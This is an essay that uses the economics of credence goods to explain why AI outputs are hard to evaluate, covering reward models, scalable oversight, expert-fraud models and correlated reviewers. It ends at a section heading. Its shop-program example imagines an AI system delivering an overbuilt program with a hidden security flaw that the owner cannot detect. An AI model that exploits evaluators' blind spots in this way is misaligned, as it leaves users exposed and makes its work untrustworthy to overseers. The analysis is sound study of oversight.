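# Search, experience and credence goods as a model of why AI outputs resist evaluation

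## The three classes of goods and how AI outputs are judged

Economists sort goods and services into search, experience and credence goods, according to when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a shirt in a shop, before paying for it. They can judge an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, only by using it. With a credence good, such as a car repair or a medical treatment, the buyer may not know even afterwards whether the seller provided the right thing, and has to trust that they did.

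The classification also fits the work of AI systems, which now write programs, reports and advice for people who often could not have produced them alone. Some faults in that work are obvious at a glance. Others appear after weeks of use, and some are never found unless somebody pays a specialist to look. The difficulty of judging output affects training as well as customers' decisions, because developers train AI systems partly on such judgments and cannot directly reward a quality that nobody can judge.

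### Nelson, Darby and Karni

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson first distinguished qualities that consumers can evaluate before purchase from those they can evaluate only afterward. Darby and Karni added credence qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) quotes their two descriptions of these qualities, which "cannot be evaluated in normal use" and are "expensive to judge even after purchase".

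These descriptions differ slightly. Under the "normal use" wording, a quality is a credence quality if normal use does not reveal it, just as driving a car does not reveal whether its old brakes were worn out. The "expensive" wording allows that someone willing to pay enough could find out, for instance by hiring another mechanic. The "expensive" wording is more useful because very little is strictly impossible to check.

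Winand Emons shows in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that a good result does not prove a treatment was necessary. New brake shoes work just as well if the garage changed the old ones too early, and a patient who has lost a healthy appendix is as well as one who has lost a diseased one. A bad result does not prove neglect either, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last checkup. The car owner and the patient can observe the result, but not what would have happened under a different treatment.

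### Attributes, evaluators and the cost of checking

The three classes apply more naturally to single attributes than to whole goods. Lantzy and colleagues give the example of a restaurant meal. A diner can learn the price of a dish before ordering (a search attribute) and its taste by eating it (an experience attribute), but cannot confirm even after the meal that the kitchen used organic ingredients (a credence attribute). Similarly, a patient knows whether the doctor was on time but usually not whether the doctor's knowledge is up to date. *The Effect of Attribute Qualities on Consumer Decision Making* (1991) reports empirical evidence that one complex service has attributes of all three kinds. When economists call a whole product a credence good, they are classifying it by its most important attributes. Lantzy and colleagues object that formal models often treat such a product as completely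 opaque, even though the buyer can judge parts of it.

The class of an attribute also depends on who is judging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a patient with a medical education might be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case there may be no credence problem. They also discuss the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. Any customer who does this can confirm that the mechanic changed the part, and one who can judge the wear on the old part can also tell whether the car needed a new one.

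Darby and Karni's cost-based wording becomes an exact rule once we specify the evaluator, meaning whoever judges the product. Let *b* be this evaluator's cost of checking an attribute before relying on the product, *a* the cost of checking it afterwards, and *w* the most the evaluator would spend to learn about it.

- If *b* is no more than *w*, the attribute is a search attribute for this evaluator.
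- If *b* is more than *w* but *a* is not, it is an experience attribute.
- If *b* and *a* are both more than *w*, it is a credence attribute.

Cost here includes time, and any skill that the evaluator would have to learn or hire. (The rule simplifies a little. Knowing beforehand is usually worth more than knowing afterwards, because the buyer can still walk away, so a fuller version would have two values of *w*.)

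A formal result supports this way of classifying goods, at least for the boundary between search and experience. *Information costs, duration of search, and turnover* (Wilde, 1981) models a buyer who looks through products with several attributes each. Whether quality is a search or an experience attribute depends on the cost of search, the cost of inspection, the price of the good and how price and quality vary across the market. Wine shows why price should matter. Buying a cheap bottle and drinking it costs less than finding somewhere to taste it first. Somebody about to buy fifty cases of the same wine will arrange a tasting, which makes taste a search attribute.

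The theory also assumes that buyers know which attributes they cannot judge, but the evidence for this is thin. Lantzy and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Ford, Smith and Swasy that found consumers more sceptical of advertising claims about experience attributes than of those about search attributes. It found no significant further difference for credence attributes, possibly because the credence claims it used were flawed. In Lantzy and colleagues' own early experiment, readers of online reviews did find credence claims less credible than experience claims.

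The people who write the reviews seem less cautious. Lantzy and colleagues compared Yelp reviews of doctors and mechanics with reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners, using a sample of 158. The reviews of doctors and mechanics focused more on credence attributes and contained more claims without supporting facts. People will apparently give opinions on qualities they can't judge, which matters wherever a company collects ratings.

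### Two meanings of "credence good"

Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces both to Darby and Karni's paper.

In the sense that Dulleck and colleagues adopt, buyers of a credence good do not know what they need, but they do observe how well off they are with what they get. Car repair is the model case. A driver whose engine needs an adjustment gets the same working car from the adjustment as from a whole new engine. A repair is therefore worth nothing to the driver if it is insufficient, and any sufficient repair is worth the same, however elaborate. With wine, a better bottle is always worth more to the drinker, and a drinker who knows the qualities and prices can choose which to buy. The driver lacks a diagnosis, and so cannot choose a repair even with a full description of each, or judge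 whether it was the right one even after seeing exactly what the garage did. A dishonest expert can therefore sell too little or too much, or bill for work that nobody did.

In the other sense of "credence good", buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. The usual examples concern how something was produced, such as organic food, dolphin-safe tuna and low-emission electricity. The buyer typically sees neither the quality nor any benefit from it. The organic ingredients in Lantzy and colleagues' restaurant fit this sense, while the mechanics in their sample of reviews fit the sense in which buyers don't know what they need.

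An inspector can verify that food is organic by visiting the farm, without knowing anything about the people who will eat it. But to verify that a car needed its new engine, an inspector has to examine the car, which means repeating the diagnosis.

### Who judges an AI output, and when

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then have it produce outputs, give each output a score called the reward, and adjust the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. How the model turns out therefore depends heavily on where the scores come from.

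Some of it comes from people. A developer pays raters to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Raters are too slow and too expensive to score every output in a training run, so the developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual version the reward model assigns each answer a number *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

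1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 for A means that raters should pick A about 88% of the time. The developer fits the reward model to raters' actual choices, then uses it to score outputs that no person has read. The model learns which answers raters preferred based on the evidence they had. If a wrong answer reads better than a right one and raters have no time to check, the model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

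Automatic checks are the other main source of reward. For a program, the check is a set of tests that compare its results with the expected ones. For a mathematics problem, it may be a stored answer, and for a formal proof, it is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. These checks take little enough computation to run millions of times, and they catch errors that a reader would miss, but each covers only what its author wrote into it. Developers also use language models as graders, usually with a list of criteria, but these graders, like human raters, have trouble judging anything that the output does not show.

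Once a developer has released the system, its users judge the outputs. A user looks over an output before relying on it, perhaps by skimming a report or checking one of its references. Later there is an outcome, such as the program crashing or continuing to run, or the tax office accepting or querying the return. Some of this information reaches the developer through complaints and feedback buttons, but it arrives late, and many things besides the output will have affected the outcome.

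When the three classes are applied to AI outputs, the equivalent of the purchase is the moment a user relies on the output, or the moment a rater or automatic check scores it, which may be seconds after it appears. A program that will fail in its third week has not failed yet when it is scored. Unless the developer waits three weeks or simulates them, a quality that the user will learn about by experience is a credence attribute for the rater, who never sees the program in use.

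Researchers expect this difficulty to grow as AI systems take on work that their evaluators could not do themselves. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let evaluators supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A developer might have one model critique another model's answer so that the rater knows where to look for mistakes. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Other proposals split a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check. All of these methods aim to lower *b*, the effort and expense of checking an output before relying on it, so that evaluators can check what they previously had to take on trust.

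### A program and its four attributes

In 2011, when people wrote the software, Dulleck and colleagues listed software provision, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city as prime examples of credence goods. Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an AI system for a program that reads each day's orders and emails every customer a delivery date.

Whether the program runs is a search attribute, because the owner can find out in a minute by trying it on yesterday's orders with the emails switched off.

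Whether it holds up for a month is an experience attribute. Sooner or later an order will arrive with no postcode, or a holiday rush will bring ten times the usual number of orders, and the owner will see what happens. A professional programmer would have written tests for some of these cases and known in advance.

The program may also contain a hidden weakness. Suppose it copies whatever a customer types in the name field straight into a command to the shop's database. A customer who typed part of a command instead of a name could then read other people's addresses, while every email still went out on time. Like the shopper who wants organic food, the owner knows she wants a secure program but cannot see whether she has one. Unlike the shopper, she might one day discover the weakness through a break-in. But the evidence is ambiguous, as it is with Emons's toothache. A year without a break-in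 does not show that the program is secure, and a break-in would not prove it faulty, since the thief may have stolen a password.

Finally, a simpler design might have worked. The AI system may have written 900 lines of code that depend on a paid email service when a setting in the shop's existing software would have done the job. The customers get the same emails either way. The owner asked for a program because she did not know what she needed. She pays for the email service every month and, like the driver with the new engine, has no reason to suspect that the expense is unnecessary.

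These labels are the owner's. Other evaluators of the same program would sort its attributes differently:

| Attribute | Shop owner | Automatic tests in training | Security-trained programmer with a day to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs | Search | Search | Search |
| It holds up for a month | Experience | Search for the cases in the tests, credence for the rest | Mostly search |
| It has no hidden weakness | Credence | Search for known kinds of weakness, credence for the rest | Mostly search |
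| No simpler design would have served | Credence | Credence | Search, after asking what the shop needs |

The tests are least useful for judging the design, because the simple solution and the elaborate one both pass. The programmer can judge it, but only by talking to the owner and working out from scratch what the shop required. Her advantage also depends on the size of the job. She can read 900 lines carefully in a day, but if the AI system had written 900,000, the hidden weakness would be a credence attribute for her too, unless somebody paid for many more days.

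## Theory: the standard model of the dishonest expert

A garage can cheat customers who cannot judge its repairs, but whether it has a reason to depends on how it earns its money. By 2006 economists had built many models of such experts, and the results seemed to conflict. Experts cheated every customer in some models, only some customers in others, and nobody in still others. Dulleck and Kerschbamer then showed that one simple model could reproduce most of these results, depending on which of four assumptions hold. Their model has become the usual starting point for work on credence goods.

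### From the posted prices to the bill

Each customer in the model has either a minor problem or a major one. A car that has broken down, for example, may need oil or a new engine. The cheap treatment costs the expert *c* and solves only a minor problem, while the expensive treatment costs *C* and solves either. Customers know that something is wrong and that the chance of a major problem is *h*, but not which problem they have. Events run in this order:

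1. The expert posts two prices, *p* for the cheap treatment and *P* for the expensive one.
2. The customer sees the prices and decides whether to visit. A visit costs the customer *d*, which covers the diagnosis and the time it takes.
3. The expert examines the problem and learns for certain whether it is minor or major.
4. The expert recommends one of the two treatments.
5. The customer accepts or, in some versions of the model, may refuse and leave.
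6. The expert provides a treatment and charges for the recommended one, which need not be the same.

The customer gains *v* if the treatment solves the problem and nothing if it does not, and pays the price and *d* either way. The expert keeps the price minus the cost of whatever treatment he or she actually provided. Before payment, the treatment is worth this much to the customer:

| | Customer has the minor problem | Customer has the major problem |
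|---|---|---|
| Expert provides the cheap treatment | *v* | 0 |
| Expert provides the expensive treatment | *v* | *v* |

The car works in three of the four cells, and a driver with a working car cannot tell which of the three applies. If the car still doesn't run, the driver can conclude that it needed the expensive repair and got the cheap one (the top right cell).

That cell is undertreatment, which wastes the whole cost of the repair because the repair achieved nothing. The bottom left cell is overtreatment, which wastes *C* − *c*, the extra cost of an engine the car did not need. Overcharging has no cell of its own. The expert correctly provides the cheap treatment for a minor problem but bills for the expensive one. This only moves money from the customer to the expert, although people who fear it may put off repairs and checkups they need.

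An expert who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat. A garage that can top up the oil and bill for a new engine will not spend money fitting one. Overtreatment is therefore a risk only when customers can see what the expert did.

### Four assumptions and a theorem

Each of the four assumptions rules out something that could go wrong.

- Homogeneity means that all customers have the same chance *h* of a major problem and place the same value *v* on solving it.
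- Commitment means that a customer who has received a recommendation goes through with treatment by the same expert. This is realistic for a broken gearbox, where the repair is almost a by-product of the diagnosis, but not for a prescription, which the patient can take to any pharmacy.
- Liability means that the expert cannot provide the cheap treatment when the customer needs the expensive one. A warranty can have this effect, and so can a customer who pays only if the car works.
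- Verifiability means that the expert cannot charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

A mechanic who hands over the replaced part provides verifiability, but only to customers who can recognise the part and be sure it came from their own car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that every driver could tell an oil filter from an air filter. Restorers of historic cars often photograph each step of the work, which serves the same purpose.

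The main result, Proposition 1, assumes homogeneity and commitment. If liability, verifiability or both also hold, "market institutions solve the fraudulent expert problem at no cost". Every customer gets the treatment they need, and nobody has to pay for an inspector or a second diagnosis.

In the proof, customers cannot judge the treatment, but they can see the price list and work out what a selfish expert would do under it. If the list rewards cheating, customers expect cheating and will pay only what the cheating expert's work is worth to them. The expert earns more with a list that removes the incentive to cheat, and so chooses one.

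The price list that removes the expert's incentive to cheat depends on the rule in force. Under liability alone, the expert charges one price for everything, so he or she has no reason to lie about which treatment was provided and saves money by choosing the cheapest one that works. Under verifiability alone, the expert sets equal markups, so that *P* − *C* = *p* − *c* and both treatments earn the same profit. If both rules apply, only overtreatment remains possible, and the list prevents it as long as the expensive treatment earns no more than the cheap one.

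Taxis come close to having both rules. The meter records the distance and the passenger pays on arrival, so the driver can cheat only by taking a detour. A fixed starting fee reduces the incentive to do so by making short trips relatively more profitable, and many cities remove it for airport trips by setting a flat fare.

### The theorem in numbers

For a laboratory experiment, Dulleck and colleagues chose values that make the theorem easy to work through. The chance of a major problem is 0.5, a solution is worth 10, and the two treatments cost the expert 2 and 6. Diagnosis is free. There is one expert for each customer, prices must be whole numbers, and each side receives 1.6 if they do not trade. Honest treatment costs 4 on average, so it creates 6 for them to share, compared with a total of 3.2 if they do not trade.

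With neither liability nor verifiability, the expert always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The customer foresees this. A treatment that works half the time is worth 5 on average, and the customer gets 1.6 by staying at home, so they will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. The expert would then earn 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 1.6 from not trading, so there is no trade. Even a price of 3.4 would leave the expert only 1.4. Both sides would gain from honest trade, but the expert cannot credibly promise to be honest.

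Liability restores the market because the customer is now sure of a solution worth 10 and will pay up to 8.4. The expert posts a price of 8 for the expensive treatment and charges it every time, so the price posted for the cheap treatment doesn't matter. The expert provides whichever treatment the customer needs, at an average cost of 4, and earns 4 on average. The customer is left with 2. Strictly speaking, the expert overcharges every customer with a minor problem, but they all expected to pay 8 when they decided to visit.

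Under verifiability alone, the expert has to choose among three kinds of price list:

| Price list | What the expert then does | Highest prices the customer will accept | Expert's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap treatment earns more | Always provides the cheap one | 3 for the cheap treatment | 1 |
| The expensive treatment earns more | Always provides the expensive one | 8 for the expensive treatment | 2 |
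| Both earn the same | Provides what the customer needs | 6 and 10 | 4 |

Equal markups require the two prices to differ by 4, the difference in costs. At prices of 6 and 10, the customer pays 8 on average, gains 2 and is willing to visit. At 7 and 11, the customer would gain only 1 and stay away. The expert therefore posts 6 and 10, because selling honest service is the most profitable option.

In the general model, a single expert can set the common markup at *v* − *d* − *c* − *h*(*C* − *c*), which is the whole gain from honest treatment. Subtracting the customer's 1.6 here leaves 4.4, or 4 in whole numbers.

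With both rules in force, the price pairs 6 and 10, 7 and 9, and 8 and 8 all lead to honest treatment and earn the expert the same. If several experts competed, they would undercut each other until most of the gain went to customers, but they would still use price lists that keep them honest.

### What returns when an assumption fails

The theorem survives the loss of either liability or verifiability, as long as the other holds. Other failures bring fraud back:

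| What fails | What returns |
|---|---|
| Liability and verifiability | Undertreatment at the higher price, or no trade |
| Homogeneity, with verifiable treatments and an expert who has market power | Overtreatment or undertreatment of some customers |
| Commitment and verifiability | Overcharging, or customers who pay for two diagnoses |

When neither liability nor verifiability holds, trade may continue if customers value a solution highly enough. If a solution were worth 12 in the example above, trade would resume, because customers would accept a price of 4 and the expert would earn 2. But every customer with a major problem would leave with it unsolved.

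Many real markets are close to this situation because liability is hard to enforce. A poor repair may hold for a few weeks, so a short guarantee can expire before the fault appears. Under a longer guarantee, the car may break down for other reasons, and its owner has less reason to look after it. In medicine, a failed treatment does not prove neglect, and a court cannot easily establish whether somebody is still in pain. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that this may explain complaints about American health maintenance organisations, which provide care to members for a constant price. A constant price makes an expert honest only if liability prevents undertreatment, and some of these organisations had obtained legal relief from liability.

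Differences between customers matter when a single expert can offer several price lists. Suppose some drivers know their cars are likely to have a major problem. The expert can offer one list with equal markups and an honest diagnosis, and another that sells the expensive repair at a bargain price with no serious diagnosis. Drivers who expect a minor problem choose the honest list. Those who expect a major one choose the bargain, and some of them get an expensive repair they did not need. If customers differ instead in how much they value a solution, the result is undertreatment. Competition removes both problems because it pushes prices down to cost, so the expert gains nothing from sorting customers.

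The third failure can arise when customers are free to take a recommendation and leave. Under liability without verifiability, honesty depends on a single price, so people with minor problems subsidise those with major ones. A rival can attract the customers with minor problems by offering only the cheap treatment at a lower price. The remaining experts then have to raise their prices, and everybody with a major problem pays for two diagnoses.

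If something prevents experts from adjusting their prices in this way, overcharging returns. In Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter's 1987 model, where payoffs are fixed, the expert sometimes lies and the customer sometimes refuses, each just often enough to keep the other undecided. Darby and Karni had made a similar argument in 1973, largely in words. They argued that a firm keeps adding unnecessary work until the extra profit no longer outweighs the risk of losing the customer. They expected firms with idle capacity to overtreat, and firms with more customers than they could serve to charge for work they had not done. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that this tacitly assumes customers can verify what work was done in the first case but not in the second.

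Customers' freedom to refuse treatment can undermine honesty even when there is only one expert. At prices of 6 and 10, a customer with a major problem pays 10 for a solution worth 10, and would do better to refuse if walking away after the diagnosis still left him or her with 1.6. To prevent this, the expert would have to lower the prices to 4 and 8, earning 2 from each treatment. Selling everybody the expensive treatment at 8 would earn just as much, so the expert would no longer gain by being honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer believed that under verifiability honest treatment would survive without commitment. But *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a later model by Fong and colleagues in which the most profitable price list can lead to full overtreatment or full undertreatment when customers are free to refuse.

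Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, lets customers pay to check a recommendation before they accept it. The model has one expert, with liability but no verifiability, and the expensive treatment costs more than solving the average customer's problem is worth. Some cheating then occurs even though all the customers are alike. If the expert never lied, nobody would pay to check, and if nobody checked, the expert would have every reason to lie. (Kim calls the cheating overtreatment, but in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's terms it is overcharging, because the customer cannot see which treatment the expert provided.)

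Customers gain nothing from trade if checking is free or prohibitively expensive. At a moderate cost they do gain, because the expert has to lower the price of the expensive treatment to make checking worthwhile for them. Kim concludes that AI diagnostic tools help customers by making checks cheaper, but that aiming for free checks would be a mistake. This warning probably applies less to competitive markets. In the model, free checks make trade efficient, and customers lose out only because a single seller can raise prices and keep the whole gain.

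### Why equal markups are fragile

An expert who charges 6 for one treatment and 10 for the other earns 4 from either, so the prices give the expert no reason to choose the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert is honest and that everybody knows it. Without this assumption, the model has other equilibria, in which customers believe that experts with equal markups mistreat them. The two economists consider such beliefs implausible and argue that even very slight guilt about providing the wrong treatment would make the expert honest.

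But slight ill will toward the customer would be enough to make the expert dishonest. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that equal markups fail if some sellers are spiteful or envious and want the customer to end up with less. They judge liability the more robust of the two rules. An expert who receives 8 for any successful treatment loses 4 by providing the expensive one unnecessarily, and few people would accept that loss just to waste a customer's time. In laboratory markets, liability has also worked much better than verifiability.

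Equal markups also require customers to know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. Suppose one garage finds a way to fit engines for 5 instead of 6. At prices of 6 and 10, it earns 4 from the cheap repair and 5 from the expensive one, so it sells everybody an engine, even though its price list is identical to an honest garage's. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2016 model by Hilger in which experts differ in this way and full honesty can be a stable outcome only if experts choose their behaviour partly at random.

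There is a simpler reason to doubt that equal markups are common. With equal markups, a garage would make as much profit on replacing a fuse as on replacing an engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expect most customers would find this outrageous and tell their friends. They suggest that the lack of equal markups is why people fear overtreatment even when they can see what the garage did and can refuse to pay if the car doesn't run.

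A garage that is always fully booked has an easier solution, because an hour spent on one car is an hour taken from another. It has no reason to cheat if every job earns the same profit per hour, and a uniform hourly rate comes close to achieving this. Emons reached the same conclusion in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, where experts have a fixed number of hours to sell and customers infer their incentives from their prices, their capacity and the number of people they serve. An expert with too few customers fills the empty hours with unnecessary repairs, unless repairs earn no profit. In Emons's model, competition eliminates that profit when there is spare capacity, so experts stay honest then too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer advise customers who cannot judge a replaced part to pick an expert with a long queue.

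### Skill and effort

The expert in the model never makes a mistake. Real experts differ in how well they diagnose, and customers may be unable to tell the good ones from the bad. Experts can also skip the examination and guess. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out both problems as less specific to credence goods, not as less important.

Effort greatly changes how the two rules compare. Suppose that a proper examination costs the expert 0.5, and that the customer cannot see whether it took place. Under verifiability with equal markups, the expert earns 4 from either treatment and saves 0.5 by guessing, so he has no reason to examine the car. The customer can verify which treatment the expert provided, but not whether he found out which one was needed. Liability at a price of 8 still works, because an expert who skips the examination has to provide the expensive treatment every time to be safe,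 at a cost of 6, whereas examining the car first costs 4.5 on average.

Lack of skill is harder to deal with, because a price list can remove an expert's motive to lie but cannot improve a diagnosis. An expert who misreads the problem can recommend the wrong treatment in good faith. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020) models experts who may be unsure of the diagnosis. In the model, this uncertainty reduces trade and makes customers less likely to get the treatment they need, and the paper's laboratory experiment had the same result.

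## Theory: reputation, certification, second opinions and separate diagnosis

An honest price list works only under liability or verifiability, and under verifiability customers must also know the expert's costs. Where these conditions fail, markets need other remedies. Which remedy can work depends on what the buyer can find out.

Search attributes hardly need a remedy, because a buyer who can inspect a product before paying can refuse a bad one. For experience attributes, economists' main answer is reputation, since a disappointed buyer can shop elsewhere next time. Credence attributes need a judge other than the buyer. Buyers who don't know what they need can consult a second expert, or a diagnostician who sells no treatment. Those who know what they want but can't tell whether they got it usually rely on an inspector who issues a certificate.

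### Reputation and the chance of detection

A winemaker who fills an expensive bottle with cheap wine saves money on that bottle but may lose the customer for good. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that the threat of losing future sales deters cheating only when the price is far enough above cost that a seller would lose more in future profits than cheating saves. Honest sellers therefore usually charge more than the perfectly competitive price. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that high quality sells at a premium, which repays sellers for what they invested in building a reputation.

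The argument depends on buyers finding out. Let *q* be the chance that customers detect the cheating and stop buying, *s* the saving from cheating once, *π* the seller's honest profit per period, and *δ* the value today of receiving 1 next period. Honesty pays if

*s* ≤ *q* · *δπ* / (1 − *δ*).

The fraction on the right is today's value of all future profits. With a profit of 1 per period and *δ* = 0.9, it comes to 9. If cheating saves 4, *q* must be at least 4/9, or about 44%.

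A higher profit can make up for a lower chance of detection, but only up to a point. If customers always notice cheating, a profit of 0.44 per period keeps the seller honest. If they notice it one time in ten, the seller has to earn 4.44, and if they notice it one time in a hundred, 44.44. The price may exceed what the product is worth to any customer well before profit reaches that level.

Customers also have to notice cheating soon enough. Shapiro's *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a lag. If the customers in the example are certain to notice but take two periods to do so, the seller can cheat three times before anybody leaves. That saves 10.84 in present value and costs only 7.29 in later profits.

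Customers can also blame a seller who did nothing wrong. In *Reputation and product quality* (Rogerson, 1980), buyers may misjudge quality even after using the product. Suppose an honest seller has a 10% chance in each period of losing all its customers by mistake. Its future profits are then worth 4.74 instead of 9, and honesty pays only if cheating raises the chance of losing the customers to at least 94%. If the chance of mistaken blame is 20%, honesty doesn't pay even when cheating is certain to be detected.

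With a credence attribute, *q* is close to zero, so even a very profitable garage risks little by selling unnecessary engines. Customers notice undertreatment, so reputation can deter that but not overtreatment.

Publishing each expert's past treatments might help, but it can also backfire. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a mechanic whose last two customers both needed new engines. If the third customer also needs one, he may refuse to fit it for fear of looking like a mechanic who replaces every engine.

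### How the risk of refusal disciplines an expert

Customers who cannot judge a repair can still get a second opinion. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, concluded that second opinions are more likely to discipline experts when visits and diagnoses are cheap, and that reputation is more likely to do so when they are expensive. The working-paper version, Wolinsky (1991), adds that experts tend to give binding estimates, which customers can compare, when diagnosis is cheap and accurate. Otherwise experts tend to bill after the work, and customers must rely on reputation to keep them honest.

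The garage from the earlier example shows how refusal works. The cheap repair costs the garage 2, the expensive one costs it 6, and half of all cars have a major problem. Liability holds, but customers cannot see which repair they got. Suppose every garage charges 4 for the cheap repair and 6 for the expensive one, and each visit costs the customer a third of a unit. On a car with a minor problem, an honest garage earns 4 − 2 = 2. A garage that lies by billing for the expensive repair earns 6 − 2 = 4, but only if the customer accepts. Lying is therefore more profitable only if more than half of these customers accept.

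Customers will not refuse for no reason, however, because another visit costs money. As in Pitchik and Schotter's model, the market can settle where both sides are undecided, and with these numbers that can happen in two ways:

| | Customers with minor problems who hear a lie at each visit | Expensive recommendations refused on a first visit |
|---|---|---|
| Less fraud | 1 in 3 | 60% |
| More fraud | 1 in 2 | 67% |

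In the first row, a customer who is told that the car needs the expensive repair has a one in four chance of having only a minor problem. The next garage is honest two times in three. A second visit therefore has a one in six chance of saving 2, so the expected saving is a third of a unit, exactly what the visit costs. In a third outcome, every garage lies to every customer with a minor problem, and nobody searches because the next garage would lie too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe the same three outcomes in a 2005 model by Sülzle and Wambach. Second opinions may therefore reduce fraud a little, a lot or not at all in markets with identical costs and prices.

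Refusal also deters lying only if garages make a profit on the cheap repair. If competition pushed the price of that repair down to its cost of 2, a garage would earn nothing by telling the truth, so it would always have a reason to lie. Wolinsky (1994), in *Competition in Markets for Credence Goods*, found that some mark-up on the less expensive services persists even under intense competition.

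### What a repeated diagnosis costs

When experts set their own prices, customers' search can produce specialists. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version of Wolinsky's 1993 result, some garages sell the minor repair at cost and post a price for the major one that nobody would accept. Their diagnosis is reliable because they gain nothing by exaggerating the problem, which would only make the customer leave. Other garages sell the major repair at cost. Customers visit a cheap garage first and go on to an expensive one only if they need the major repair. Wolinsky's real-world example was drivers who try a backyard garage before going to a certified dealer.

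Everybody is honest in this arrangement, but the second diagnoses cost money. A garage that charged everybody a flat 4 could cover its average cost, and its customers would spend 4.33 including the visit. Any one customer could cut that to 3.50 on average by trying a specialist first and using the flat-price garage only for a major problem. But once all customers do this, the flat price has to rise to 6, and the average customer spends 4.50, more than if nobody had been able to shop around. In this example, shopping around makes the flat price of 4 unsustainable whenever a visit costs less than 2.

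Mistaken diagnoses add a further cost. Wolinsky found that when experts can be wrong, one customer's search harms others by tending to raise prices.

In *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, Liu and Moriya (2025) give patients a reason to search even when they expect doctors to be honest. Patients care about a doctor's manner as well as the diagnosis, so some will visit a second doctor only to find one they like better. They may then discover by accident that the first doctor lied. This risk of discovery makes full honesty possible at fixed prices if visits are cheap and the gain from lying is not too large.

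It also means that a booking platform can make experts less honest by improving the matches. Suppose match scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each customer values a match at half its score, and each additional visit costs 0.01. In an honest market, customers then keep searching until they find a match of at least 0.8, so 80% of them leave the first expert they see. If the platform removes every match below 0.5, customers search for a match of at least 0.86, but only 72% leave the first expert. Lying becomes safer because fewer customers hear a second diagnosis.

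Cheap second opinions can give experts another reason to lie. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2006 model by Alger and Salanié in which experts recommend the expensive treatment to everybody, because a customer who learned that the problem was minor could take that diagnosis to a cheaper rival.

### When the expert's effort is hidden

Equal markups give an expert no reason to put effort into a diagnosis that the customer cannot observe. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, examine whether second opinions provide that reason. All services in their model cost the same, so an expert has no motive to knowingly recommend the wrong one and is tempted only to skip the diagnosis and guess.

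The customer can't judge a single recommendation but can compare two. The model has so many possible services that two guesses almost never match. If two experts recommend the same service, both must have diagnosed the problem.

The more reliable experts are, the less reason customers have to compare them. If every expert diagnosed carefully, customers would accept the first recommendation, and an expert could then guess without being caught. So in any outcome where some experts diagnose carefully, others guess, and some customers pay for more than one diagnosis.

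Price competition can make this worse. Suppose a proper diagnosis costs the expert 0.5 and gives an even chance of selling the service. The expert will diagnose properly only if the service earns a profit of at least 1, and rivals may push the profit below that. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found that using price controls to limit price competition would raise welfare. The quality of experience goods also depended on a profit that the seller was afraid to lose.

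Advisers may also behave worse because they know that somebody else will check their advice. Sah and Loewenstein's *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* reports four experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available, and the bias grew when they knew that opinion was of low quality. A weak check can therefore be worse than its error rate suggests, because it can also make the original advice more biased.

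### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Two experts can both do the work and still make the same error if they learned the same mistaken method or relied on the same faulty instrument. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than it seems.

Let *e* be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular flaw, and let *r* be the correlation between two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if they miss flaws independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss the flaw is

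*e*² + *r* · *e*(1 − *e*).

The first term is the chance for independent reviewers, and the second is the addition due to shared mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of flaws, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

When two equally skilled reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer is half as useful as an independent one. A less skilled reviewer could be the better choice. If the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws, an independent second reviewer who misses 40% would leave only 8% undetected by both, compared with 12% for the equally skilled but correlated reviewer.

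Adding reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because all reviewers reach the same verdict on half of the flaws and judge the other half independently. A third reviewer then reduces the share of flaws missed from 12% to 10.4%, and no number of reviewers can reduce it below 10%. Each added reviewer also raises the number of false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound work, two independent reviewers will together object to 19% of it.

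Correlation between reviewers' errors is especially important for AI reviewers because they are cheap enough to use by the dozen. Models that learned from much of the same text may well share mistakes, and researchers have measured the overlap.

### Separating diagnosis from treatment

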